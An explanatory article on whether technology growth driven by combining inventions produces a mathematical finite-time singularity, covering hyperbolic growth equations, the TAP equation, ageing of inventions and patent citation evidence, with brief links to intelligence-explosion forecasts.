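# Does combining technologies lead to a mathematical singularity, and does computing follow one?

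## What is a finite-time singularity, and how does it differ from fast growth?

A finite-time singularity is a point at a finite time where a quantity in a mathematical model goes to infinity. The curve 1/(100 − t) has one at t = 100. Its value grows past every bound as t approaches 100, and at t = 100 the formula divides by zero. Mathematicians also call such a point a pole.

In an influential account, the economist Brian Arthur argues that inventors make new technologies largely by combining existing ones. The number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of technologies. Ten technologies form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If every pair has some chance of yielding a new technology, each addition speeds up the next, and the simplest model of this process reaches infinitely many technologies on a calculable date. Some researchers have drawn that conclusion about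 invention in general, and others have fitted curves of the same shape to the performance of computers. Both claims depend on a distinction that everyday talk of "exponential" progress obscures: growth can be very fast, and can keep getting faster forever, without reaching infinity at any finite time.

### Doubling times

The doubling time, meaning how long a quantity takes to double, separates the kinds of growth better than raw speed does.

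Linear growth adds the same amount every year. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by one a year takes 100 years to double, another 200 to double again, and another 400 to double a third time. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so the doubling time stays the same however large the quantity gets. At 1% a year, compounded continuously, it is about 69 years.

Growth is superexponential when the doubling time shrinks, but the term covers two different kinds of growth. In double exponential growth, the logarithm of the quantity grows exponentially, and the doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time reaches zero at a finite date. For example, if the first doubling takes 50 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 100 years, so the quantity grows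 without limit as year 100 approaches.

The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones make the same distinction for whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their "Type I" explosion, growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at every date, while in "Type II", output becomes infinite in finite time. They add that people who predict a date for "the singularity" do not all mean the same type. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes growth that is faster than exponential but has no finite-time singularity as an important and neglected class. This class is easy to overlook because people who notice that growth is accelerating can assume that it leads to a singularity.

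### The equation and its pole

Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016), in *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, write the growth in the number of inventions N as

dN/dt = μN^(1+z)

Here μ sets the pace and z, the feedback exponent, sets how strongly the existing stock speeds up new additions. Dividing by N gives the percentage growth rate, μN^z. At z = 0 that rate is constant and growth is exponential. At z = 1 additions are proportional to N², which is roughly proportional to the number of pairs, so this is the case of pure pairwise combination. (Linear growth fits in too, at z = −1.)

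To solve the equation for z other than 0, divide both sides by N^(1+z) and integrate from time 0, when N = N0:

N0^(−z) − N^(−z) = zμt

Rearranging gives

N(t) = (N0^(−z) − zμt)^(−1/z)

When z is above 0, the bracket starts positive and loses the same amount every year. It reaches zero at

t = 1/(zμN0^z)

and since the formula raises the bracket to a negative power, N goes to infinity there. When z is below 0 the bracket grows instead, and N stays finite for ever.

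If N0 = 100, μ = 0.0001 a year and z = 1, the initial growth rate is 0.0001 × 100, or 1% a year, and the solution simplifies to the hyperbola 10,000/(100 − t). The table compares it with three other curves that also start at 100 and initially grow by 1% a year. The double exponential, 100 × exp(e^(0.01t) − 1), also has the same initial acceleration as the hyperbola.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic (z = 1) |
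|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 150 | 165 | 191 | 200 |
| 75 | 175 | 212 | 306 | 400 |
| 87.5 | 187.5 | 240 | 405 | 800 |
| 99 | 199 | 269 | 543 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 200 | 272 | 557 | pole |
| 200 | 300 | 739 | about 59,500 | no meaningful value |

At year 50, halfway to the point where the hyperbola becomes infinite, it is only about 5% above the double exponential. By year 200, the double exponential is very large but still finite, while the hyperbolic formula gives an impossible value of −100 technologies.

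A finite-time singularity can be far in the future. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, point out that a model has one whenever the growth rate rises with any positive power z of the quantity, however small. But the date depends heavily on z. If the initial growth rate is 1% a year, the singularity comes after 100/z years. With z = 0.1 that is a thousand years, and a quantity that starts at 100 reaches 287 after the first century, compared with 272 under plain exponential growth. Showing that z is above zero therefore shows that the model has a singularity, but not that anything dramatic happens in the next few generations.

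A small change to a growth equation can also determine whether its solution reaches infinity in finite time. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010) gives two examples. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the quantity, as in dX/dt = (1 + log X)X, the result is a double exponential. If the logarithm is squared, so that dX/dt = (1 + (log X)²)X, the solution starting from X = 1 is exp(tan t), which goes to infinity at t = π/2. "Progress feeds on itself" is a fair description of both equations, so it isn't enough to determine which one applies.

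Nobody in this literature expects a real quantity to become infinite. Johansen and Sornette treat singularities as idealisations that signal a change of regime in the real system, and Sandberg compares them to the singularities in theories of gravity, which mark the limits of the theory. Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) argue in *The singularity as a phase transition* that people who dismiss hyperbolic models because infinity is absurd have misread them, since the pole marks the date beyond which nobody can extend the trend. On this reading, the growth law has to fail by that date and may fail long before. Collapse, a plateau or some new kind of growth could follow, and the equation does not predict which.

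### The other meaning of "singularity"

The broader notion of a technological singularity, in which technical progress transforms human affairs beyond prediction, has a separate history. It goes back to an obituary by Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, which recalls a conversation with the mathematician about accelerating technology. Technology seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam reports this in one sentence and gives no equation. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term in complex analysis for a point where a function behaves more wildly than it does at a pole, and Ulam does not explain how literally von Neumann meant it. Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales suggest that he was thinking of a finite-time singularity, but they acknowledge that this is a guess.

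Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) made the phrase famous and changed its meaning. For Vinge, the essence of the event is the creation of superhuman intelligence, after which "our models must be discarded", whereas he thought von Neumann had still been talking about normal progress. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, but he based these dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and no curve in his essay goes to infinity. Aghion and colleagues read him as apparently predicting a Type II explosion. Sandberg's reading seems safer. He notes that the essay contains no quantitative model, and that Vinge's feedback could produce either a pole or merely accelerating growth, depending on its exact form.

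By 2010 the word had collected so many uses that Sandberg sorted them into nine.

| Label | Meaning | The claim |
|---|---|---|
| A | Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| B | Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of better technology |
| C | Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still, in a strong feedback loop |
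| D | Emergence of superintelligence | Minds beyond the human level come into existence |
| E | Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to foresee |
| F | Phase transition | The world shifts to a new form of organisation |
| G | Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises payoffs and instability together until a crisis comes |
| H | Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-curve, and the singularity is the moment when it begins to slow |
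| I | Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some domain becomes infinite in finite time |

Only the last is the mathematical sense, and Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible. Several of the others are compatible with a pole but don't require one. Exponential growth is enough for A, and D could happen under linear growth if machine ability rose steadily through the fairly narrow range of human ability. In H, the singularity is the point where acceleration stops, which is close to the opposite of a pole.

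People who confuse the senses of "singularity" can mistake a good hyperbolic fit to a data series for evidence that superintelligence is coming. Sandberg was more worried about critics who notice that infinite progress is physically impossible and conclude that they can ignore every other meaning on the list.

### Counting technologies and measuring one of them

In the equation of Solé and colleagues, the growing quantity, N, is the number of inventions, and its natural unit is the patent. Each invention adds exactly one to N, whether it is the transistor or an improved hinge.

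Claims about computing usually rest on a measure of performance rather than a count of technologies. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) studied six such measures: storage per unit of volume, bandwidth, calculations per second, and a cost-based version of each. They kept only the data points that set a record, so an invention that breaks no record adds to the count of technologies but not to the performance series. Engineers can also raise performance by refining an existing design or making it more cheaply, without adding a new kind of technology. The study's computing data run from mechanical calculators to supercomputers but cover only four families of machine.

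If the count did have a pole, the effect on performance would depend on how the two are linked. If physics sets a ceiling, as Carnot's theorem does for the efficiency of power plants, then infinitely many inventions would raise performance to the ceiling and no further. If performance rises with the logarithm of the count, it strictly has a pole on the same date, since the logarithm also grows without bound. But in the worked example, half a minute before year 100, the count has reached about ten billion while performance has risen to only five times its starting value. Someone watching only performance would have no idea that anything unusual was about to happen.

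The inference from performance to count is just as weak, and the inference from computing to the whole economy is weaker still. Aghion and colleagues find that arithmetic became about 10^11 times faster between Colossus, the British codebreaking machine of 1943, and the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer of 2016. Economic growth did not speed up to match. Their explanation is that when production needs several essential inputs, the ones that are hardest to improve limit growth. Anyone who argues from a pole in one quantity to a pole in another needs to explain the link, which is often the most doubtful part of the argument.

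### From combination to a date

Arthur conjectured that combination drives the rapid growth of technology. Solé and colleagues take the further claim, that such growth should be hyperbolic and have a pole, from a 2013 paper that Solé and Valverde wrote with four others. One of the four, J. Doyne Farmer, also worked on the computing data described above. The claims about combination and computing developed among the same few researchers, which may be partly why they so often appear together.

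For a forecaster, the choice between an exponential and a hyperbola matters much more than a percentage point of growth. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite time, while an exponential never does. A forecaster who mistakes a hyperbola for an exponential will keep revising the projection upward, and it will still be too low. In the worked example, growth is 2% a year at year 50, and projecting that rate forward gives 544 technologies by year 100. At year 75 the rate is 4%, and the revised projection for year 100 is 1,087, which is also too low.

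The same mathematics now appears in arguments about artificial intelligence. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) uses a similar feedback law. When returns to research are high enough, its pole lies at 1/(εcA0^ε), which is the expression derived above with ε in place of z, c in place of μ, and A0, the starting level of AI technology, in place of N0. The paper starts from the best-known date predicted from hyperbolic growth, Friday 13 November 2026, which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot obtained in 1960 by fitting a curve to world population. Such a formula gives a date with no margin of error, and it does not show how early one could distinguish a hyperbola from an ordinary exponential in the data.

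## When does combining existing technologies produce a singularity?

### Counting combinations

A set of n technologies contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and, more generally, C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) groups of k technologies. The total number of groups of two or more is 2^n − n − 1. Each technology is either in a group or out of it, which gives 2^n groups, and the subtraction removes the empty group and the n groups with one member.

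| Technologies | Pairs | Groups of three | Groups of four | All groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 210 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 4,845 | 1,048,555 |
| 300 | 44,850 | 4,455,100 | 330,791,175 | about 2 × 10^90 |

Going from 10 technologies to 20 roughly quadruples the number of pairs but multiplies the number in the last column by about a thousand. Adding one technology to n existing technologies creates n new pairs, but it more than doubles the number of groups of all sizes because the new one can join any existing group.

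These counts are rough. Most groups would make nothing useful, but one set of parts can make several products. *Biocosmology* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) describes a Lego kit whose 300 or so pieces can make a starship, a speeder or a walker.

More importantly, the table doesn't include time. To get a growth law, a modeller has to assume how many of the possible combinations inventors realise each year, and the same growth in possible combinations can produce different laws depending on that assumption. If inventors realise ten pairs a year however many exist, growth is linear. If the share of pairs they realise is inversely proportional to the number of technologies N, yearly additions are proportional to N²/N = N, and growth is exponential. If the share stays constant, additions are proportional to N² and the model has a pole.

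### Arthur's account of invention

In his 2009 book *The Nature of Technology*, Arthur argues that new technologies arise by combining existing ones, and that each new combination can become a component of others. *An -ology of technology*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, lists two further principles: each component is a technology in miniature, and every technology exploits some effect or phenomenon. Newly discovered phenomena therefore supply some building blocks too. In *Does Technology Evolve?* (2009), Arthur adds that most new technologies are useful only for their own purpose and never become building blocks.

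Arthur also tried the idea on a computer with Wolfgang Polak. They used only logic circuits because, as Arthur explains in *An Experiment in Evolution*, a computer would struggle to judge whether papermaking combined with the Haber process does anything useful. Their system, described in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004), builds new circuits out of existing ones and keeps a new circuit as a building block only if it meets one of a set of needs. They found that the system could create complicated circuits, but only by first creating simpler ones to use as components.

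That is decent evidence that combination plus selection can build complicated things. It doesn't show how the pace of invention depends on the number of existing technologies, and that relationship determines whether there is a singularity.

### The pairwise model

Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, the preprint of their 2016 paper, borrow the missing growth law from chemistry. When a reaction needs two molecules to meet, its speed is proportional to the number of possible meetings. Suppose every pair of inventions produces a new one at the same rate, c per year. N inventions form about N²/2 pairs, so

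dN/dt = μN², with μ = c/2

This is their general equation with the feedback exponent z equal to 1, so the pole is at t = 1/(μN0). If each invention needs k components instead of two, N grows at a rate proportional to N^k, and the pole exists for every k above 1.

The model treats all inventions as equally good components, which contradicts Arthur's remark about building blocks. If only a fixed one in ten technologies can serve as a component, only one pair in a hundred counts, and the singularity still occurs but takes a hundred times as long to arrive. It could disappear if the usable fraction shrank as the number of technologies grew, for example because old ones fell out of use.

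Losses can prevent a singularity. If a fixed share δ of technologies disappears each year, then dN/dt = μN² − δN. The stock shrinks towards zero if it starts below δ/μ, and reaches infinity in a finite time if it starts above that level.

Another, less visible assumption is that every pair keeps yielding inventions at the same rate forever. Suppose instead that inventors try each pair only once, and that one trial in a thousand succeeds. A hundred technologies form 4,950 pairs, which yield about five inventions. Those five form about 500 new pairs with the original hundred, these pairs yield half an invention more on average, and the process stops before the stock reaches 106. In general, if each trial succeeds with probability p, inventors run out of untried pairs when they start with fewer than about 1/(2p) technologies, which is 500 here. If they start with more, each invention creates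 enough new pairs to keep the supply going. If they also try a constant share of the untried pairs each year, the growth law approaches N² again and the pole returns.

### Building the TAP equation

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that could be made in one step from what already exists. The Space Shuttle, for instance, could not have been built before rockets existed. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018), which Kauffman co-wrote, turned the idea into an equation for the number of distinct goods in an economy. Later papers changed the details, so the equation now has several versions.

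Call the number of items at step t M(t). A share δ of them disappears during the step, much as the car finished off carriages and harness shops, which leaves (1 − δ)M(t). (The TAP papers mostly write this loss rate as μ.) Next come the additions. There are C(M, 2) pairs, and a share α_2 of them produce a new item during the step. A share α_3 of the C(M, 3) groups of three do the same, and so on up to the single group that contains all M items:

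M(t+1) = (1 − δ)M(t) + Σ α_i C(M(t), i), summed from i = 2 to M(t)

The coefficients α_i normally fall as i rises, because larger combinations are harder to find and test. Some versions start the sum at i = 1, so that a single item can also give rise to a new one. Koppl and colleagues use this term for changes like toolmakers' repeated modifications of the axe. The aeroplane, by contrast, combined two items, the glider and the internal combustion engine. Koppl and colleagues also set every coefficient beyond i = 4 to zero.

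If all the coefficients equal α, the sum is α(2^M − M − 1), which is α times the last column of the earlier table. If they fall geometrically, as α_i = α^i, the binomial theorem gives (1 + α)^M − 1 − αM. Even with α = 0.01, where each additional component makes success a hundred times less likely, the geometric decline only changes the base of the leading term from 2 to 1.01. Additions still grow exponentially with M, and they in turn increase M.

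Combining technologies can produce a singularity because new items can be reused in further combinations. In *Biocosmology*, Cortês and colleagues call this property "opacity". Once items 1 and 2 have produced item 3, item 3 counts as an item like any other and can combine with 1 or 2 again. Without opacity, they argue, the calculation would go back to counting arrangements of a fixed set of parts.

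With every coefficient set to 1 and no losses, the number of items, M, goes from 2 to 3, 7, 127 and then about 1.7 × 10^38. Part of this growth is double counting, because the equation makes the same items again at every step. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023) subtract the duplicates in *The TAP equation* and get 2, 3, 6, 59 and 6 × 10^17, so the growth is still extremely fast.

### A long plateau, then an explosion

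With small coefficients, the same equation produces a curve that stays almost flat for a long time and then shoots up. Cortês and colleagues ran the equation from two starting items under various assumptions and counted a run as having blown up once M passed 10^10.

| Coefficients | Loss rate per step | Steps to blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| All equal to 0.01 | 0 | 85 |
| All equal to 0.0001 | 0 | 7,800 |
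| All equal to 0.01 | 0.004 | 167 |
| All equal to 0.01 | 0.004999 | 686 |
| All equal to 0.01 | 0.01 | never |
| Pairs 0.1, then 10 times smaller per extra item | 0 | 18 |
| Pairs 0.01, then 100 times smaller per extra item | 0 | 144 |
| Pairs 0.001, then 1,000 times smaller per extra item | 0 | 1,392 |

Most of the plateau is spent waiting for the first few new items. With equal coefficients, each new item at least doubles the number of possible combinations, so the wait for the next one is at most half as long. Together, the waits add up to at most twice the first one. Smaller coefficients or heavier penalties lengthen the plateau roughly in proportion, but they don't prevent the explosion.

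Losses can prevent the explosion, but only if they exceed additions from the start, in which case the stock dies out. The critical loss rate, at which losses exactly cancel the initial additions, is 0.005 here. At any lower rate the explosion always comes, and even a loss rate within 0.02% of the critical value only delayed it from step 85 to step 686. *Reaction Diffusion TAP* (2023) extends the model over space. Growth is still explosive in this version, but innovation travels in waves that can also end in extinction.

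In another variant, single items give rise to new ones much more often than combinations do. Cortês and colleagues set the single-item rate to 0.01 and the coefficient for every combination to one in a million. The stock then grew by very close to 1% per step for about 200 steps and exploded near step 210, when it contained only about 17 items. Past exponential growth therefore doesn't rule out a singularity, though it isn't evidence that one is coming either.

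Cortês and colleagues concede in *Biocosmology* that the coefficients must be tiny, since people took thousands of years to go from tens of tools to hundreds. With equal coefficients, α has to be about 5 × 10^−91 for 300 tools to yield one new tool per step, and the same α would yield about a thousand new tools per step at 310 tools. No historical toolkit grew like that. Geometric coefficients are less extreme, because growth doesn't explode until M is comparable to 1/α, but the modeler still has to choose α so that the takeoff happens in the right century.

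Koppl and colleagues use a model of combining technologies to explain the Industrial Revolution. They argue that tinkering at an unchanging success rate was bound to produce a takeoff eventually, without any special cause such as English institutions or Calvinism. Their model tracks world output since AD 1 reasonably well. But output in the model also depends on population, which they took from historical estimates, so part of the upward bend comes from the population data. An ordinary exponential, which has no singularity, also looks flat and then steep on a linear scale. The shape of the output curve is therefore compatible with the model but can't establish that there is a singularity.

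### Whole items and random luck

The equation is deterministic and allows fractions of an item. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, instead modelled the stock as a whole number, with new items arriving one at a time at random moments in continuous time. They proved that, if no items are lost, the stock still reaches infinity in a finite time with probability 1.

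The proof adds up the waiting times between inventions. With n items, the average wait for the next is one divided by the total rate of invention. If that rate is proportional to n, the waits behave like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no finite sum, so the stock never reaches infinity. If every pair contributes, the waits shrink like 1/n² and have a finite sum, so the stock reaches infinity in a finite time. For example, if each pair produces an item at an average rate of one per unit of time, the expected time from two items to infinity is 2, half of which is the wait for the third item. By the time the stock reaches 100, the expected time left is only about 0.02.

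In their main example, Steel and colleagues started with ten items and used coefficients of 0.01^i for combinations of i items, including single items (i = 1). The explosion came after 241.73 units of time on average, with a standard deviation of 12.26. Most of that time was spent on growth from single-item changes, which account for about 96% of the rate of invention at ten items. Growth at 1% per unit of time takes 230 units to get from 10 to 100 items, and combinations become important only at around 100 items.

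With losses, the process either explodes or dies out, again with probability 1. Steel and colleagues ran ten simulations with a loss rate of 0.01, which exactly offsets the single-item term, and seven exploded while three went extinct. Once a run reached around 100 items, it exploded quickly, but before then it could still go extinct. With half that loss rate, their upper bound on the chance of extinction falls to (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand.

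### A hyperbolic rate and a logarithmic count

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, worked out what the curve looks like when both the stock and time are continuous. They used coefficients of the form α^i, started the sum at i = 1 and left out losses. For large M the equation is then approximately

dM/dt = νe^(βM), with β = ln(1 + α)

where ν sets the time scale. Let ρ stand for the rate of invention, dM/dt. Differentiating once more gives dρ/dt = βρ², which is the pairwise equation with ρ in place of N. So the rate of invention follows a hyperbola, with a pole at T = 1/(βρ0) if ρ0 is the rate at time 0. The number of items is the integral of the rate:

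M(t) = M0 + (1/β) ln(T/(T − t))

This also goes to infinity at T, but only logarithmically. When α = 1, each halving of the remaining time adds one item. After 99% of the time to T has passed, the stock has gained fewer than seven items, whereas under the pairwise model it would have grown a hundredfold.

Allowing combinations of every size makes the count diverge more gently because the rate is so sensitive to M that a few extra items raise it enormously. This changes where to look for a hyperbola when testing the models. With pairs only, the count itself is hyperbolic, but with combinations of all sizes the hyperbola appears in the rate, and the count may look unremarkable until just before the singularity. Bellina and colleagues criticise earlier authors for missing this difference and treating hyperbolic population growth and the hyperbolic pace of major evolutionary milestones as the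 same process.

### Does the pole come from treating steps as continuous?

Papers on the TAP equation disagree about whether it has a singularity. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) says the continuous version has a pole. In the step-by-step version, each step adds a finite amount, so M always stays finite, however large it gets. *The TAP equation* treats this as an artefact of using steps. Bellina and colleagues argue instead that real systems are discrete and the pole is an artefact of the continuous limit.

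A simple example of pairwise combination is M(t+1) = M(t) + 0.01M(t)², starting from M(0) = 10. The continuous version, dM/dt = 0.01M², goes to infinity at t = 10. The discrete version is still finite at t = 10, at about 61. Over the next six steps it reaches 99, 197, 583, 3,981, 162,505 and 2.6 × 10^8, and at step 17 it passes 10^14. Shorter steps, with proportionally smaller additions, bring it closer to the continuous curve.

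| Length of step | M at time 10 | First time above 10^14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 17 |
| 0.1 | about 300 | 11 |
| 0.01 | about 1,900 | 10.12 |
| Continuous | pole | just before 10 |

Bellina and colleagues are right about the mathematics: a model with steps of fixed length has no pole. The fixed step removes the pole because anything invented during a step can't be built on until the next one. Inventions also come in whole numbers, but Steel and colleagues showed that this doesn't remove the pole as long as the waits between inventions can become arbitrarily short. If real inventions need some minimum time before others can use them as components, the fixed-step model is the better description, and its step length should be about that minimum. Real inventions don't arrive in synchronized steps, but some minimum lead time seems very likely.

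The steps must have a true minimum length, though. Bellina and colleagues illustrate their argument with 27 milestones, from the first stars to the internet. Their fitted continuous curve has its pole around 2058. Their step-by-step calculation puts the next milestones at about 2045 and 2065. They call the second date purely speculative, but take it as showing that the discrete model runs past the singularity. However, the steps in this calculation get shorter. Each lasts as long as the current wait between milestones, and with their fitted β of 0.513, each wait is 1/1.513, or about 66%, of the one before. From 1970, the waits run 45 years, 30, 20, 13 and so on, and they add up to about 133 years. Infinitely many milestones would therefore arrive before about 2103, so the calculation still has a singularity, about 45 years later than the continuous curve's.

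If there is a true minimum lead time, the growth law could in principle continue past the pole date, and how far past depends on the lead time. If we rescale the example so that the pole is 100 years away, the stock passes 10^14 in year 110 with a lead time of one year, and in year 170 with a lead time of ten years.

Late in the pairwise example, the number of digits roughly doubles at every step, so growth is double exponential. The full TAP equation grows even faster, because each new value becomes the exponent of the next. A total of 10^14 inventions would be more than 12,000 for every person alive today. Long before reaching that total, inventors would have stopped turning a constant share of all pairs into new inventions, whether or not the equation has a singularity.

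## Does the singularity survive when old technologies fall out of use?

In the pairwise model, a steam-age valve is as likely to end up in a new invention as last year's microchip. In a 2016 paper, Solé and colleagues studied what happens when older inventions become less likely to serve as components, which they call ageing. Whether the singularity survives depends on how quickly inventions age and on whether they age as years pass or as newer inventions arrive.

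### Weighting inventions by age

Suppose each new invention combines k existing ones. An existing invention's chance of being one of the k falls with a, the number of inventions made since. Call this relative chance its weight, w(a), and call the sum of all the weights the usable stock, R. Then

dN/dt = μR^k, where R = ∫ w(a) da from a = 0 to a = N

If nothing ages, every weight is 1 and R equals N, so setting k = 2 recovers the pairwise model. Inventions age only as new ones appear, not with calendar time, so if nobody invented anything for a century, no invention would age.

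### Power-law ageing

Solé and colleagues first try a weight that falls slowly, w(a) = a^(−γ), where a larger γ means faster ageing. With γ = 1/2, an invention with 10,000 successors has a tenth of the weight of one with 100. For γ below 1, integrating gives

R = N^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

dN/dt = [μ/(1−γ)^k] × N^((1−γ)k)

This is the general growth equation from earlier, with a feedback exponent of z = (1−γ)k − 1. There is a pole when z is above 0, which means

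k > 1/(1−γ)

With two components per invention, the condition is 2(1−γ) > 1, so γ must be below 1/2. With three, it must be below 2/3.

| γ | Growth law for k = 2 | Growth law for k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | N², pole | N³, pole |
| 0.25 | N^1.5, pole | N^2.25, pole |
| 0.5 | N, exponential | N^1.5, pole |
| 0.6 | N^0.8, no pole | N^1.2, pole |
| 2/3 | N^0.67, no pole | N, exponential |
| 0.75 | N^0.5, no pole | N^0.75, no pole |

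So mild ageing doesn't remove the singularity, though it can postpone it greatly. At k = 2 and γ = 0.45, z is only 0.1, and in the earlier example the pole was a thousand years away at that value.

More components per invention can compensate for faster ageing, but not once γ exceeds 1. At γ = 0.9, a pole would require more than ten components per invention. Above γ = 1, the formula for R no longer applies, because it would give the newest inventions infinite weight. If their weight is finite instead, the total weight of all inventions stays below a fixed limit, however many there are. R and the rate of invention are then limited too, so no value of k produces a pole.

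### Exponential ageing

The second kind of ageing is much harsher on old inventions. The weight is w(a) = e^(−γa), so it falls by the same percentage with every new arrival, and

R = (1 − e^(−γN))/γ

which can never exceed 1/γ. With pairs, the growth law becomes

dN/dt = μ′(1 − e^(−γN))², where μ′ = μ/γ²

While N is much smaller than 1/γ, hardly any technologies have had time to age, so the bracket is close to γN and the law reduces to dN/dt = μN², the pairwise hyperbola. Once N is much larger than 1/γ, the bracket is close to 1 and inventors add a constant μ′ inventions a year, so growth is linear. Solé and colleagues show that the same change happens for any number of components above one.

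They illustrate this with μ′ = 2 × 10^5, N0 = 5,000 and γ = 2 × 10^−6. These values give μ = 8 × 10^−7, so the early hyperbola has its pole at 1/(μN0) = 250 years. Solving the full equation gives the following.

| Year | Stock without ageing | Stock with ageing | New inventions per year with ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20 |
| 100 | 8,333 | 8,264 | 54 |
| 200 | 25,000 | 23,200 | 411 |
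| 240 | 125,000 | 74,000 | 3,790 |
| 250 | pole | 144,000 | 12,500 |
| 260 | no meaningful value | 488,000 | 77,700 |
| 270 | no meaningful value | 1,970,000 | 192,000 |
| 300 | no meaningful value | 7,950,000 | 200,000 |

The percentage growth rate rises every year until about year 262, when it peaks at 16%, and then falls, so nothing special happens at year 250. A forecaster who assumed pure pairwise growth would put the pole at year 256 based on the growth rate in year 200, at year 260 based on the rate in year 240, and at year 266 based on the rate in year 260. The predicted date keeps moving later, but for 260 years the data would seem to confirm that a singularity was coming.

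In the 2014 preprint, Solé and colleagues started the model's time in 1750, which puts the spurious pole in 2000. In the published version, they start it at zero and add that they do not intend the model to reproduce the patent record.

The "black hole" of their title is the set of inventions whose weight has fallen below half of the newest invention's. With these values, an invention enters it after about 347,000 newer ones, so the black hole first appears around year 258. From then on, each new invention moves an older one into it, leaving only the newest 347,000 or so outside. By year 300, these make up about 4% of everything ever invented.

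An economic model had the same ceiling two decades earlier. In *How High Are the Giants' Shoulders*, Caballero and Jaffe (1993) also assumed that an idea's usefulness declines exponentially with the number of newer ideas. They found that if researchers learn of new ideas immediately, doubling the pace of invention adds knowledge twice as fast and makes old knowledge obsolete twice as fast. The two effects cancel exactly, so each researcher is no more productive than before.

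The ceiling also removes the pole from the TAP equation, which allows combinations of every size. If combinations of i items have the coefficient α^i, additions per step can't exceed about e^(αR), and R can't exceed about 1/γ. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.001, the limit is about 22,000 new items per step. Because the limit grows exponentially with 1/γ, it may be too high to matter in practice.

### Modifying one invention or combining two

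Some inventions modify a single predecessor, for example by applying a patented device in a new field. Solé and colleagues therefore also study a model that mixes two terms, one with k = 1 and one with k = 2, each with its own rate of ageing.

In the case they examine most closely, single-item inventions initially add 8.5% per unit of time and dominate until about t = 50, so early growth looks exponential. Paired inventions then dominate and growth accelerates, until ageing limits them as well. Their parameters imply ceilings of about 570 single-item inventions and 1,250 paired inventions per unit of time, so growth becomes linear again. With slower ageing in the paired term, the curve comes close to diverging within the period they plot.

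Solé and colleagues suggest, as a first approximation, that the first term could stand for new kinds of technology and the second for patents that combine existing kinds. Many people would take an exponential phase followed by faster growth as the first sign of a singularity, but here it leads to a straight line.

### Counting age in years

All of this assumes that newer inventions are what make old ones obsolete. Suppose instead that an invention loses a fixed share of its weight every year, 1/τ, whatever else anyone invents. New inventions enter the usable stock at full weight, so for pairs

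dR/dt = μR² − R/τ

This is the pairwise model with losses, and it has a pole whenever R starts above 1/(μτ):

t = −τ ln(1 − 1/(μτR0))

With the μ and the 5,000 starting inventions from the example above, there is a pole only if the lifetime τ exceeds 250 years, which is exactly the time to the pole without ageing. A lifetime of 1,000 years delays the pole from year 250 to year 288, a lifetime of 500 years delays it to year 347, and a lifetime of 300 years delays it to year 538.

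The two assumptions lead to opposite outcomes because only one of them makes ageing speed up along with invention. In the example of Solé and colleagues, an invention loses about 63% of its weight by the time 500,000 newer ones have appeared. That takes 25,000 years at the initial pace of 20 inventions a year, but only two and a half years at the final pace. If ageing depends on years instead, an invention's lifetime stays the same, so inventions barely age in the short time left before the singularity.

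If both kinds of ageing operate at once, the one based on newer inventions wins. The equation becomes

dR/dt = μR²(1 − γR) − R/τ

and R still can't exceed 1/γ, however small γ is. But a small γ leaves room for an enormous expansion first. If γ in the example were ten times smaller, the final rate of invention would be 20 million a year instead of 200,000.

### Do patents age by the calendar?

In principle, the patents that new patents cite can show whether technologies age with the passing of years or with the arrival of newer patents. The two kinds of ageing look identical if inventors file the same number of patents every year, but they differ when filing speeds up. *The NBER Patent Citation Data File* (Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg, 2001) reports that successful US applications stayed near 65,000 a year until 1983 and then climbed to almost 140,000 by the mid-1990s. A patent that stays useful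 until 650,000 newer ones have appeared would last ten years at the first rate but less than five at the second, while a patent with a fixed ten-year life would be unaffected. The comparison has to use citations per available patent, because a surge in filing also leaves more young patents to cite.

Caballero and Jaffe ran a test of this kind on a random sample of 12,592 US patents granted between 1975 and 1992, with about 82,000 citations to earlier ones. When they measured age by the number of new ideas instead of by years, the sum of squared errors fell by about 30%. They estimated that the rate of obsolescence had risen from about 3% a year in 1900 to 10–12% in 1990. The estimated rise comes from their model, in which faster invention causes faster obsolescence, so it isn't independent evidence.

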